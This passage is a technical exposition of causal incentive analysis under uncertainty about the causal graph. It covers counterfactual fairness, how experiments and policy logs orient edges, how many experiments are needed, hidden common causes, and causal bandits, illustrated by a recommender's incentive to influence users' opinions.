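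Now keep D = 1 but give X the value it would have had under D = 0. Utility is 1 only for users whose V would be 1 under both decisions. Their share could differ:

- If everyone with V = 1 under D = 0 also has V = 1 under D = 1, the share is 40 per cent. Expected utility falls by 0.2.
- If nobody has V = 1 under both decisions, the share is zero. Expected utility falls by 0.6.

Both models have the same graph and give the same results in every experiment, because no experiment can show the same user under both decisions at once. Both have an instrumental control incentive on X, but three times as much utility depends on it in the second.

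The problem arises here because the decision affects V, which affects utility both through X and by another route. The earlier opinion model had no such variable when O → W, so we could calculate the fall in utility exactly.

### Fairness when the graph is partly known

The procedure can be used to assess fairness because Everitt and colleagues' theorem links response incentives to counterfactual unfairness. If the procedure returns "never" for a response incentive on a sensitive attribute, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair, whichever graph is correct. If it returns "always", every graph allows models in which every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. If it returns "depends", the analyst needs to know more about the directions of the arrows.

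Zuo and colleagues instead choose which inputs a predictor may use. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. They sort the variables into definite descendants, possible descendants and definite non-descendants of the attribute, then compare two methods. "Fair" uses only definite non-descendants, and "FairRelax" also uses possible descendants.

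The experiments tested these methods on random graphs with 10 to 40 variables, 100 graphs of each size. Each CPDAG came from the true graph instead of being learned from data, and some correct background knowledge was then added. Unfairness is the average difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction if their sensitive attribute had been different. Error is measured as root mean squared error.

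| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Fair | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

Removing only the sensitive attribute left most of the unfairness, because other inputs still carried its effects. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the fairness requirement, since even a fair predictor that knew the true graph had a much larger error than one that used every input. Not knowing the graph raised the error by a further 7 per cent with 10 variables, 21 per cent with 30 and 4 per cent with 40. Results also varied widely between graphs of the same size.

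There is no uncertainty about descendants if the sensitive attribute has no causes in the graph. All its edges then point away from it, so its critical set for any other variable is either empty or contains one of its children, and the procedure can return only "never" or "always". Zuo and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually reasonable, because an attribute such as sex is not caused by education or salary. The assumption is less plausible for political affiliation.

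They applied the assumption to a dataset of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and average mathematics grade as the target. The learned graph made four variables descendants of sex: study time, going out, and weekday and weekend alcohol consumption. The method, which left out sex and these four variables, had an unfairness of 0 and an error of 3.509. A predictor that used everything had an unfairness of 0.761 and an error of 3.490, and one that left out only sex had an unfairness of 0.250 and an error of 3.482. The zero depends on the learned graph being correct, because if the search had missed an effect of sex on another input, the method would still have used that input.

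The causal search can also return a different class on a different sample. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by auditing an existing classifier across many graphs. It illustrates the role of the graph with a model that predicts benefit fraud from income. Suppose being a local instead of an immigrant adds 0.2 to income, on a scale from 0 to 1. A local with an income of 0.9 would then have had 0.7 as an immigrant, and the audit compares the model's predictions for these two incomes. If nationality did not affect income, both incomes would be 0.9 and the predictions would be the same.

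Their method resamples the data, learns a CPDAG from each resample, lists all the graphs it represents and fits a causal model to each one. It then measures how much the fairness results vary between the models. In a synthetic test with a sensitive attribute A and two other variables, 100 resamples gave 327 graphs in total. Specifying that A came before the other two reduced this to 109. The average variance of a logistic regression's scores across the graphs fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

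Pooling the graphs gives more weight to resamples that determine fewer arrows, because their classes contain more graphs. The 327 graphs came from only two different CPDAGs, and that total is possible only if 91 resamples gave a class of three graphs and nine gave a class of six. Those nine resamples supplied 54 graphs, or 17 per cent of the pool.

Valério and colleagues also report that the method found well-known biases with high confidence in data on criminal reoffending and on income. However, its confidence bounds don't account for errors in the analyst's background knowledge. In the synthetic test, forbidding an arrow from A to one of the other variables reduced the variance of a random forest's scores from 0.0183, with only the order specified, to 0.0017. It also reduced the share of predictions that changed with A. An analyst who wrongly ruled out that arrow would therefore get a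 more favourable audit with narrower confidence bounds.

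## How experiments narrow the set of graphs

When an incentive verdict depends on an undirected edge, an experiment can determine the edge's direction without background knowledge. If the analyst knows the decision's inputs, one experiment on a variable determines all four incentive verdicts on it. Trying out new policies determines none of the verdicts that the list of inputs does not already determine.

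### Setting a variable

In a hard intervention, the experimenter sets one or more variables to chosen or random values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. This removes every arrow into those variables from the graph and leaves all other arrows in place. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend Verma and Pearl's theorem to experimental data. If the analyst has data from both before and during the experiment, two Markov-equivalent graphs remain indistinguishable exactly when the experiment removes the same edges from both.

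An experiment on a set S shows the direction of every edge with exactly one end in S. If a is in S and b is not, the edge between them remains if it is a → b and disappears if it is b → a. An edge with both ends in S disappears whichever way it points, and an edge with neither end in S remains whichever way it points. Meek's rules then extend the new directions to other edges.

In grade prediction, the undirected edges form the line race — high school — education — grade, which is consistent with four directed graphs. Suppose a lottery assigns pupils to high schools. If the lottery changes their education but not their race, the first two edges are race → high school → education. Meek's first rule then gives education → grade, so this one experiment determines the whole graph. If the lottery changed race but not education, two graphs would remain, because the edge between education and grade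 could point either way.

Hauser and Bühlmann show that on a line of any length, an experiment on the starting variable reveals the direction of every edge. An experiment on any other variable reveals the direction of every edge on the side away from the start, so an experiment on the middle variable reveals at least half the directions.

They also prove that the undirected parts of the resulting graph can be oriented independently of one another, as in a CPDAG. The misleading cycles that some MPDAGs contain cannot arise from experiments alone.

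Observational data matter because randomising a variable hides its causes. With only experimental data, an analyst who sets X and sees no change in Y cannot tell whether Y causes X or the two are unrelated. Hauser and Bühlmann show that other experiments can replace the observational data, as long as each variable is left alone in at least one of them. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) notes that the search for the graph also needs faithfulness to hold in every experiment.

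### Changing a mechanism

Many real experiments are soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing that dependence. Hauser and Bühlmann conjectured that their result also holds for soft interventions, and Yang, Katcoff and Uhler proved it in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018). When observational data are also available, a soft intervention on a set of variables distinguishes exactly the same graphs as a hard intervention on the same set.

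Their proof adds a node ζ to the graph for each experiment, with an arrow to every variable the experiment targets. Two graphs are indistinguishable exactly when their enlarged graphs have the same adjacencies and v-structures. The enlarged graph contains the v-structure ζ → X ← Y if Y causes the targeted variable X, and the chain ζ → X → Y if X causes Y.

In the recommender example, the background attribute A and profile H are two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. If A is political affiliation, a campaign might raise the share of users with A = 1 from 50 to 70 per cent while affecting H only through A, if at all.

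- If A → H, the share with H = 1 rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent.
- If H → A, the share with H = 1 stays at 50 per cent.

The campaign identifies the arrow even though most users keep their affiliation.

### Logs from two policies

Replacing one policy with another changes only the rule for the decision D, so it is a soft intervention on D. Yang and colleagues show that an analyst without observational data can use one experimental dataset as the baseline, so either policy's log can serve as the baseline here. With both logs, the analyst can therefore determine the direction of every edge at D, including which variables are its inputs.

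Changing the prescribing policy would show whether the clinic in the earlier example measured blood pressure before or after prescribing the drug. In the first log, half the patients received the drug and half had high blood pressure. Suppose that under a new policy 90 per cent receive it. If the clinic measured blood pressure first, half the patients will still have a high reading. If it measured afterwards, the share will rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent.

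If the analyst already knows D's inputs, a second or later log does not narrow the set of graphs further, because all graphs in the restricted class predict the same consequences for every policy.

Companies that run recommender systems routinely compare policies by assigning users to them at random. These tests can show that certain posts change opinions and increase watch time. But however many policies a company tests, it cannot tell from the results whether opinions affect watch time or watch time affects opinions, so it cannot tell whether the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

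The argument assumes D has the same possible inputs under both policies. If the new policy uses a variable that the old one did not, D's parents differ between the logs. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) covers this case by giving each intervention its own graph, and obtains an equivalence criterion similar to Yang and colleagues'.

### One experiment for each variable

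Suppose the analyst knows D's inputs and runs an experiment on another variable X alone. The following derivation shows that every incentive verdict on X is then the same in all the remaining graphs:

1. Every edge at X has exactly one end in the experiment's target, so X has the same parents in every remaining graph.
2. The minimal reductions of these graphs imply the same independences. X also has the same parents in each reduction, because the deleted arrows all point into D.
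3. X therefore has the same descendants in every reduction, for the same reason that D has the same descendants once its inputs are known.
4. So D is a descendant of X in all the reductions or in none, which settles the response incentive. The same is true of the utilities, which settles value of control.
5. Whether X is a descendant of D was already settled. Together with step 4, this settles the instrumental control incentive.

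Value of information was the same for every graph in the restricted class before the experiment. An analyst who does not know D's inputs can learn them from a second policy's log, so the experiment on X and the two logs are enough.

Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, study an agent that experiments to find the most rewarding intervention. When the causal graph is a tree, an experiment on X shows whether X is an ancestor of the variable that generates the reward, and directs all the edges leading away from X. They conclude that in this case the agent can learn to act well without recovering the whole graph. They detect ancestors by checking whether the average reward changes, so they assume that intervening on an ancestor changes the average reward by at least some minimum amount.

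An experiment on X should be used to direct the edges at X, and the verdict on a response incentive should then be read from the minimal reduction. Simply changing X and seeing whether the decision changes can give the wrong answer. If a university's current model uses gender, changing the gender on application forms will change its predictions, but there is no response incentive on gender because an optimal model can ignore it.

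### Testing the recommender

Knowing that the profile H was the decision's only input left four graphs for the recommender. The edges A — H and O — W were still undirected, where O is the user's later opinion and W is watch time. Four verdicts depended on the directions of these edges.

| Experiment on | Edges it directs | Verdicts still open |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | all four |
| A or H | A — H | value of control and instrumental control incentive on O |
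| O or W | O — W | response incentive and value of control on A |
| A and O together | both | none |
| O and W together | neither | all four |

Two single-variable experiments are enough to determine every incentive verdict, and so is one experiment that sets A and O independently of each other. A team that cares only about the control incentive on opinion needs one experiment, on either O or W.

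The last row shows a problem with experiments whose target includes both ends of the edge. Suppose a team tries to change opinions by showing users a persuasive video, and the time users spend on it counts towards watch time. The video then acts directly on both O and W, so watch time would change even if opinions had no effect on it.

In the numerical model of opinion and watching, a clean experiment would easily distinguish O → W from W → O. Among users shown D = 1, 78 per cent normally keep watching. If the team set O to 0, this share would fall to 30 per cent under O → W and stay at 78 per cent under W → O. If the team instead stopped users from watching by setting W to 0, the share of these users with O = 1 would stay at 80 per cent under O → W and fall to about 36 per cent under W → O.

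If the recommender is retrained during the experiment, its policy changes too, so the experiment acts on both O and D. This doesn't matter for the edge O — W, which still has only one end in the target, but the team should compare users who had the same profile and saw the same posts.

### How many experiments are needed

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in 2005 that recovering a whole graph over N variables can take up to N − 1 experiments if each experiment randomises one variable (*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, 2012). If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 1,000 variables, this reduces the worst case from 999 experiments to 10.

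Testing many edges at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Each variable gets a different binary label. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for each pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of them. The extra experiment in the formula randomises nothing and shows which pairs are adjacent. An analyst with observational data already has this information.

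An experiment can often randomise only a few variables at once. If the limit is k, and k is less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the worst case as

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k).

With 64 variables and at most eight randomised per experiment, this is 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 experiments, compared with 63 if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time.

These worst cases are graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent. Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, find the exact number for any given graph. Suppose an expert proposes a graph from the equivalence class, and we want to check it with single-variable experiments. The smallest number that can confirm it is the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered arrow. (An arrow is covered if its two ends share all their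 other parents.)

The reasoning uses Chickering's theorem about reversing covered arrows:

- Reversing one covered arrow gives another graph in the class that differs only in that arrow. No experiment can rule it out without targeting one end of the arrow and not the other.
- Any other graph in the class can be reached by reversing arrows on which the two graphs disagree, and the first of these is covered in the proposed graph. If experiments have confirmed every covered arrow, they have ruled out every alternative.

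For the recommender graph with A → H and O → W, 30 graphs remain possible if we know that the utility has no children but don't know the decision's inputs. The graph's covered arrows are A → H, D → O and O → W. Each of them starts or ends at A or O, so experiments on those two variables are enough to confirm the graph. If we also know the decision's inputs, we no longer need to check D → O, but the minimum is still two experiments.

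The minimum number of experiments can vary between graphs in the same class. Choo and colleagues give an example where some graphs need three experiments and others four. *Active causal structure learning with advice* shows that the minimum never varies by more than a factor of two within a class.

Finding an unknown graph is harder than confirming a proposed one. Choo and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. For a graph with n variables, it needs at most about log n times as many experiments as confirming the true graph, and no algorithm can do better when the graph is a line. With 100 variables in a line, one experiment on the starting variable would direct every edge. An analyst who does not know where the line starts may need six experiments, each on the middle variable of the remaining segment.

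Answering an incentive question usually takes fewer experiments than identifying the whole graph. In the earlier example where such a line of variables ends at one that points to the decision, the first variable in the line is an ancestor of the decision in only one of the 100 graphs. One experiment on that first variable shows whether this graph is the true one.

*Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) studies experiments that aim to find the directions of only a chosen set of edges. When the graph is known, the smallest sufficient set of experiments can be computed efficiently. When the graph is unknown, there are cases where one well-chosen experiment would be enough, but any search algorithm may need as many experiments as there are variables in the smallest set that includes an endpoint of every chosen edge.

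For incentives on one variable X, one experiment is enough even in this worst case. The edges that matter all meet at X, so the smallest set of variables touching them is X itself. For incentives on k variables, k experiments are always enough.

Choo and Shiragur also prove that combining two experiments never allows Meek's rules to direct an edge that neither experiment had directed alone. Since a list of the decision's inputs is equivalent to an experiment on D, a team can work out what each possible experiment would add to its design knowledge without considering every combination.

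These results assume no hidden common causes and unlimited data from each experiment. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that all experiments cost the same. Choo and colleagues extend their method to variables that cost different amounts to change, which matters for incentives because a platform can usually change watch time more cheaply than opinions.

### Differences between environments

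A news event can act as a natural experiment. If it changes opinions in one country, and nothing else about the system differs between that country and another, comparing the two is equivalent to a soft intervention on O. Suppose that among users shown D = 1, the share with O = 1 is 80 per cent in the first country and 50 per cent in the second. If O → W, the share who keep watching will be 78 per cent in the first and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 per cent in the second. If W → O, it will be 78 per cent in both.

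It is hard to know what differs between the data being compared. If the news event also gave people more free time, it affected both O and W, and the comparison cannot determine the direction of the edge between them. Yang and colleagues list several methods that do not require knowing which variables an intervention targeted, but note that none is guaranteed to find the correct class of graphs, even with unlimited data.

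Comparing last year's log with this year's has the same problem, because the users may have changed as well as the policy. Running both policies at the same time on randomly chosen users avoids this.

Assumptions about functions and noise can also direct edges without any experiment. Suppose we know that an effect equals its cause plus independent noise. Let X and the noise each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that Y = X + noise is 0, 1 or 2. The data fit the assumption for X → Y, since the noise has the same distribution for both values of X. We can rule out Y → X because the noise would then depend on Y, as X is certain when Y is 0 or 2 but could be either value when Y is 1.

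Yang and colleagues cite results of this kind for nonlinear relationships or non-Gaussian noise. These results don't help in the opinion example, where O and W are binary and we have assumed nothing about how one depends on the other. Both directions fit the data perfectly, so any preference between them would have to come from an assumption about that dependence.

### Letting the agent adapt

The experiments described so far show how the world works under a given policy. Another approach is to change how the world works and see whether the agent changes its policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

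The main example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It slips and goes the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left finds it 30 per cent of the time. If someone changes the probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns of this, it should start choosing left.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mechanism intervention, because it changes the rule that determines where the cheese is. An object-level intervention would move the cheese once, after the mouse finished learning, so the mouse could not adapt. Earlier sections took as given which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use both kinds of experiment to work this out.

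A mechanism intervention could also test for a control incentive on opinion. Suppose we could swap the effects of the two kinds of posts, so that D = 1 leads to O = 1 for 20 per cent of users and D = 0 leads to it for 80 per cent. If O → W, the expected utility would be 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for D = 1 and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for D = 0, so a retrained recommender would switch to D = 0. If W → O, the retrained recommender would keep choosing D = 1, because opinions would not affect its reward.

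Such a test can miss an incentive. If the posts merely stopped affecting opinions, and half of users had O = 1 whatever they saw, the recommender would still choose D = 1 even if the graph contained O → W. The recommender must also be retrained because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, most reinforcement learning policies do not adapt once training ends. They therefore usually regard the training process, not the finished policy, as the agent.

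They suggest running these experiments in software simulations, where they are easy to run. This works for questions about the agent, but a simulation of users contains whatever arrow between O and W its programmers put there, so running experiments on it cannot establish which arrow is correct for real users.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one version. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

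### What optimal policies reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, suppose that we could learn an agent's optimal policy under any of a large set of changes to individual variables. They show that, for almost all decision tasks, these policies determine the causal graph over the ancestors of utility, along with the graph's probabilities.

The method mixes interventions in different proportions to find the point where the best decision changes. Suppose the recommender must choose D without seeing the profile H. As before, users watch for an hour if D = H = 1, for 0.6 hours if D = H = 0, and not at all otherwise. Normally half of users have H = 1, so the best choice is D = 1.

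Now suppose an experimenter sets A to 1 for a fraction q of users and to 0 for the rest. If A → H, the share with H = 1 becomes 0.1 + 0.8q, and the best choice switches from D = 0 to D = 1 when q passes about 0.34. If H → A, the best choice is D = 1 for every q. Whether the policy switches as q increases therefore shows which way the arrow points, and the value of q at which it switches gives information about how strongly A affects H.

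The "almost" in the theorem excludes tasks where a variable affects utility without affecting which decision is best. In the paper's example, X changes only the spread of utility, not its average, so we can learn nothing about X from the optimal policy.

The theorem also applies only when the decision does not affect utility through other variables in the graph, so it does not cover most questions about instrumental control. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which likewise treats shifts as interventions, cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect utility through other variables.

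This does not remove the need for experiments. A log records one policy under one set of conditions, whereas Richens and Everitt assume access to the best policy under every shift in a large set. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly requires a "robustly capable" agent's policy to be optimal under any shift. If such an agent existed, questioning it about hypothetical shifts could replace experiments on users, but training one would probably require data from many of those shifts.

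### Experiments that are costly or harmful

Nobody can randomise a person's race or age, and deliberately changing users' political opinions to study a recommender would be hard to justify. But an experiment on either end of an edge can direct it, so to direct O — W, a platform could limit some users' watch time instead. This is less intrusive, though if W → O, it would change some opinions too.

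An experiment could direct the edge A — H by editing the stored profile (H) instead of changing the user's political affiliation (A). But editing the profile doesn't change what the user has read. If reading affects both affiliation and the profile, reading needs its own node in the graph, and editing the profile will not show whether reading changes affiliation.

Soft interventions offer another option, since a small nudge identifies the same arrows as forcing the variable. But small nudges require more people. Suppose a platform compares users shown D = 1 with a similar group whose opinions it also tries to change. A standard calculation, with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, gives the following sizes if O → W:

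| Change in the share with O = 1 | Change in the share who keep watching | Users per group | Opinions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 80 to 0 per cent | From 78 to 30 per cent | about 13 | about 10 |
| From 80 to 75 per cent | From 78 to 75 per cent | about 3,100 | about 155 |

The gentler, "soft" experiment changes about 15 times as many opinions in total, though it might still be preferable if each change is slight or temporary. Asking for volunteers would make the small, strong experiment easier to defend.

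Data from other environments can reduce the number of experiments needed. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study an agent seeking the most rewarding intervention when some variables cannot be manipulated. Their method uses such data to bound the reward from each available action, then discards actions that cannot be the best. When the agent knows only an equivalence class, Park and Lee search for interventions that could be optimal in at least one graph in the class.

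Some experiments are unnecessary because the result would not change what the developer does. If a team plans to penalise the recommender for any change in opinions, the penalty needed to make the recommender choose D = 0 is the same whether O → W or W → O. An experiment on opinions is worth considering only if the team is choosing between that penalty and a remedy that depends on the arrow, such as a path-specific objective.

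## Hidden common causes and the choice of where to intervene

So far, the data have included every common cause of the variables in the graph, but real logs rarely do. A recommender's log may show what users watched but not how bored they were. If the log includes every input to the policy, hidden causes don't change the verdicts on value of information. They do make verdicts about control harder to establish, because a hidden common cause can make one variable appear to affect another.

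### Tails, arrowheads and circles

A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) shows how the recorded variables are related when some causes are hidden. Park and Lee describe its two kinds of edge. X → Y means that X is an ancestor of Y, though they may also share a hidden cause. X ↔ Y means that neither is an ancestor of the other, so hidden causes must explain why they are dependent.

Several MAGs can imply the same independences. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents all of them in one drawing, as a CPDAG does for ordinary causal graphs. Each end of an edge in a PAG has one of three marks:

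- A tail at X means that X is an ancestor of the other variable in every MAG in the class.
- An arrowhead at X means that X is not an ancestor of the other variable in any of them.
- A circle at X means that X is an ancestor of the other variable in some of the MAGs but not in others.

Suppose that A and B are dependent, but independent given Y. The PAG is A ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ B, which represents five MAGs:

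- A → Y → B
- A ← Y ← B
- A ← Y → B
- A ↔ Y → B
- A ← Y ↔ B

The first three graphs are the two chains and the fork, which share a CPDAG when there are no hidden causes. The last two are possible only when hidden causes are allowed. Any other combination of marks would make Y a collider, which would contradict the independence of A and B given Y.

Suppose A and B are independent, but dependent given Y. If we assume there are no hidden causes, this pattern identifies the graph A → Y ← B. If we allow for hidden causes, the PAG is A ∘→ Y ←∘ B. The data still show that Y causes neither A nor B, but no longer show that A or B causes Y.

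The Fast Causal Inference algorithm finds the PAG from independences, much as Verma and Pearl's procedure finds a CPDAG. It needs more orientation rules than Meek's because it must determine each end of an edge separately.

### Value of information survives

Suppose the log records the decision D, all of its inputs, the utility and a variable X. The earlier formula for the effect of a new policy still holds for the recorded variables alone, because the ratio of new to old policy depends only on D and its inputs, so summing over the hidden variables does not change it. We can therefore still use the log to predict the effects of every policy based on recorded variables and to calculate the value of observing X, provided the agent tried every decision in every context under the logged policy.

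The graphical verdict also holds when there are hidden variables, because it depends only on D's inputs and on d-separations among recorded variables. Two graphs that share these agree on whether X has value of information, even if their hidden variables differ. We cannot determine from the log the value of observing something it omits, such as boredom.

Two other results need no change. D still has the same recorded descendants in every graph, so the verdicts on impact incentives are the same too. A requisite observation still has a response incentive and value of control, because it affects the utility through the decision.

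All of this fails if the logged policy used an unrecorded input. In an example from Park and Lee, physicians choose between two treatments by the patient's age, which is not recorded, giving treatment 0 to the oldest 20 per cent and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 20 per cent. In the records, the recovery rate is zero for treatment 0 and 25 per cent for treatment 1, so treatment 1 looks better even though it would cure half as many patients.

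### Value of control may not

Suppose a recommender with no inputs makes a choice D between long and short videos. Let X be whether a user subscribes to a paid newsletter, and let U be the hours they watch. Half of users subscribe. Subscribers watch long videos for an hour, other users don't watch them at all, and everyone watches short videos for 0.4 hours.

D and X are independent, but dependent given U. If there are no hidden causes, the only possible graph is D → U ← X, which admits value of control on X. If there may be hidden causes, the edge between X and U is X ∘→ U, which means that X may cause U, share a hidden cause with it, or both. For example, the newsletter may make people watch, or people who are interested in the subject may both subscribe and watch.

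| Best average hours | X → U | Hidden interest causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses D only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent observes X first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agent chooses D and X | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The value of information is 0.2 in both cases, but the value of control is 0.5 in one and zero in the other, so the verdict on control changes from "always" to "depends".

The same thing can happen to the other incentives. In the earlier recommender example, the edge between the background attribute A and the profile H could point either way. If hidden common causes are allowed, it could also be A ↔ H, perhaps because family background affects both, and then there is no response incentive on A. A passing mood could also affect both the user's opinion O and the watch time W. If the edge between them is O ↔ W, there is no instrumental control incentive on the opinion.

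The newsletter team could settle the question without forcing anyone to subscribe. Suppose it offers a discount Z to randomly chosen users, and the discount changes who subscribes but can affect viewing only through subscription. There are three possible results:

- If Z is related to viewing, but not among users with the same subscription status, X affects U and they share no hidden cause.
- If Z is unrelated to viewing overall, but related to it among users with the same subscription status, X and U share a hidden cause and X has no effect on U.
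- If Z is related to viewing in both comparisons, X affects U and they also share a hidden cause.

In the first case, Park and Lee call the arrow X → U visible, meaning that X and U cannot share a hidden common cause. One sufficient condition is that some variable, here Z, has an edge with an arrowhead at X and is not adjacent to U.

### A control incentive that survives

The content-recommendation example contained an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions that was the same in every equivalent graph. It remains so when we allow for hidden causes, even if we don't know the recommender's inputs. The derivation uses the independences in the original diagram:

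1. Original opinions and posts are not adjacent, and influenced opinions are a collider between them. Both edges therefore have an arrowhead at influenced opinions.
2. Original opinions and clicks are not adjacent, and influenced opinions are not a collider between them. Since the edge from original opinions has an arrowhead there, the edge to clicks must have a tail, which gives influenced opinions → clicks.
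3. Suppose posts were not an ancestor of influenced opinions. The edge between them would then have an arrowhead at posts. None of posts, the model of opinions or original opinions is a collider on the remaining route, so we would get posts → model of opinions → original opinions → influenced opinions. This makes posts an ancestor after all, so the supposition is false.

Every graph in the class therefore has a directed path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. The arrow from influenced opinions to clicks is also visible because of the edge from original opinions.

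### Which variables are worth setting

The most developed theory of decisions under this kind of uncertainty concerns the slightly different question of where an agent should intervene. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward. In the structural causal bandits that Lee and Bareinboim introduced in 2018, each action sets some variables to chosen values or sets none. The agent knows the causal graph but not the probabilities, and uses the graph to rule out some actions before trying any.

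If there are no hidden common causes, it is optimal for the agent to set the direct causes of the reward. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives an example with a hidden common cause where this is not optimal. Let X₁ and L be independent fair bits, with L hidden. X₂ is 1 if X₁ and L differ, and the reward Y is 1 if X₂ and L differ. The graph is X₁ → X₂ → Y, with L affecting both X₂ and Y.

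The two comparisons with L cancel out, so Y equals X₁, and setting X₁ to 1 always gives a reward of 1. Setting X₂ to either value breaks its connection with L, so the average reward is 0.5.

With two binary variables, the agent has nine possible actions: it can do nothing, set one variable (four ways) or set both (four ways). Park and Lee show how the graph reduces these to four:

1. Once the agent has set X₂, also setting X₁ makes no difference, so it can drop the four joint actions.
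2. Doing nothing gives an average of the rewards from X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the agent can drop this action too.

These steps illustrate two definitions. A set of variables is a **minimal intervention set** if no smaller set within it gives the same expected reward in every model with the graph. A minimal set is **possibly optimal** if, in at least one model, its best action beats the best action on every other minimal set. Possible optimality, like an admitted incentive, is a property of the graph, so a possibly optimal set may not be optimal in the model at hand.

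Both properties have graphical tests when the graph is known. A set is minimal if every variable in it has a directed path to Y that avoids the others. The test for possible optimality removes all edges into the set, drops variables that are no longer ancestors of Y, and builds a "territory" around Y. The territory starts as Y alone and repeatedly gains the descendants of its members and any variables that share a hidden cause with a member, until no more can be added. The set is possibly optimal exactly when it consists of all variables outside the territory that are parents of a variable inside it.

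In the example, {X₂} passes because removing the edges into X₂ shrinks the territory to Y alone, whose only parent is X₂. {X₁} passes because the territory is {X₂, Y}, and its only outside parent is X₁. The empty set fails because it has this same territory, which has X₁ as an outside parent.

### Minimal for the class but not for any graph in it

Park and Lee extend the path test to PAGs. A path is possibly directed if its marks allow every edge to point from start to finish. A set is minimal for the PAG exactly when each of its variables has a possibly directed path to Y that avoids the other variables in the set.

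In the PAG A ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ B, both A and B have such a path, so {A, B} is minimal. But no single MAG in the class makes both of them ancestors of Y, because that would require A → Y ← B, which the data rule out.

Park and Lee's two models for this PAG show how this happens. In the first, the graph is B → Y → A. B is 1 with probability ε, and Y and A each equal their parent except for an error with probability ε. The second model swaps A and B. With ε = 0.1, the expected rewards are as follows.

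| Action | B → Y → A | A → Y → B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Set A to 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Set B to 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Set both to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

To show that {A, B} is minimal, we must show that neither {A}, {B} nor the empty set can always replace it. The first model rules out {A}, the second rules out {B}, and either one rules out the empty set. The definition permits this because it asks for a model for each smaller set:

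*for every smaller set, there is a model in which the rewards differ.*

If we reverse the order, the condition becomes stricter:

*there is a model in which, for every smaller set, the rewards differ.*

No model satisfies the second condition here. In the first model, B alone does as well as the pair, and in the second, A alone does. Park and Lee call sets that meet the stricter condition definitely minimal. The name may be misleading, because such a set only has to be minimal in one MAG in the class, not all. The same difficulty arose when two response incentives were each possible but could not occur together.

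An agent that must act once, without knowing which of these two models is correct, has good reason to set both variables. A bandit can drop that option because it has time to try A and B separately.

### Searching the class

Park and Lee's search finds every set that is possibly optimal in at least one MAG in the class. They prove that this collection always includes an optimal action, whichever MAG is correct. The procedure tests each candidate set as follows:

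1. Reject the set if it fails the path test for the PAG.
2. Take each variable in the set, and then Y, and try every way of replacing the circles at that variable with tails and arrowheads. Discard any choice that fits no MAG in the class.
3. After each choice, apply the orientation rules to the rest of the graph. Abandon the choice if the variable no longer has a path to Y that avoids the rest of the set.
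4. When no circles remain at these variables, build the territory around Y. Accept the set if it matches the territory's outside parents for any combination of choices.

In step 4, the territory spreads across every edge that is not a visible arrow, since the two variables it joins may share a hidden cause. The search doesn't have to list every MAG, because it can leave circles elsewhere in the graph. It can still be slow, since a single candidate may have 2^(kp) combinations when there are k variables to process, including Y, and at most p circles at each variable.

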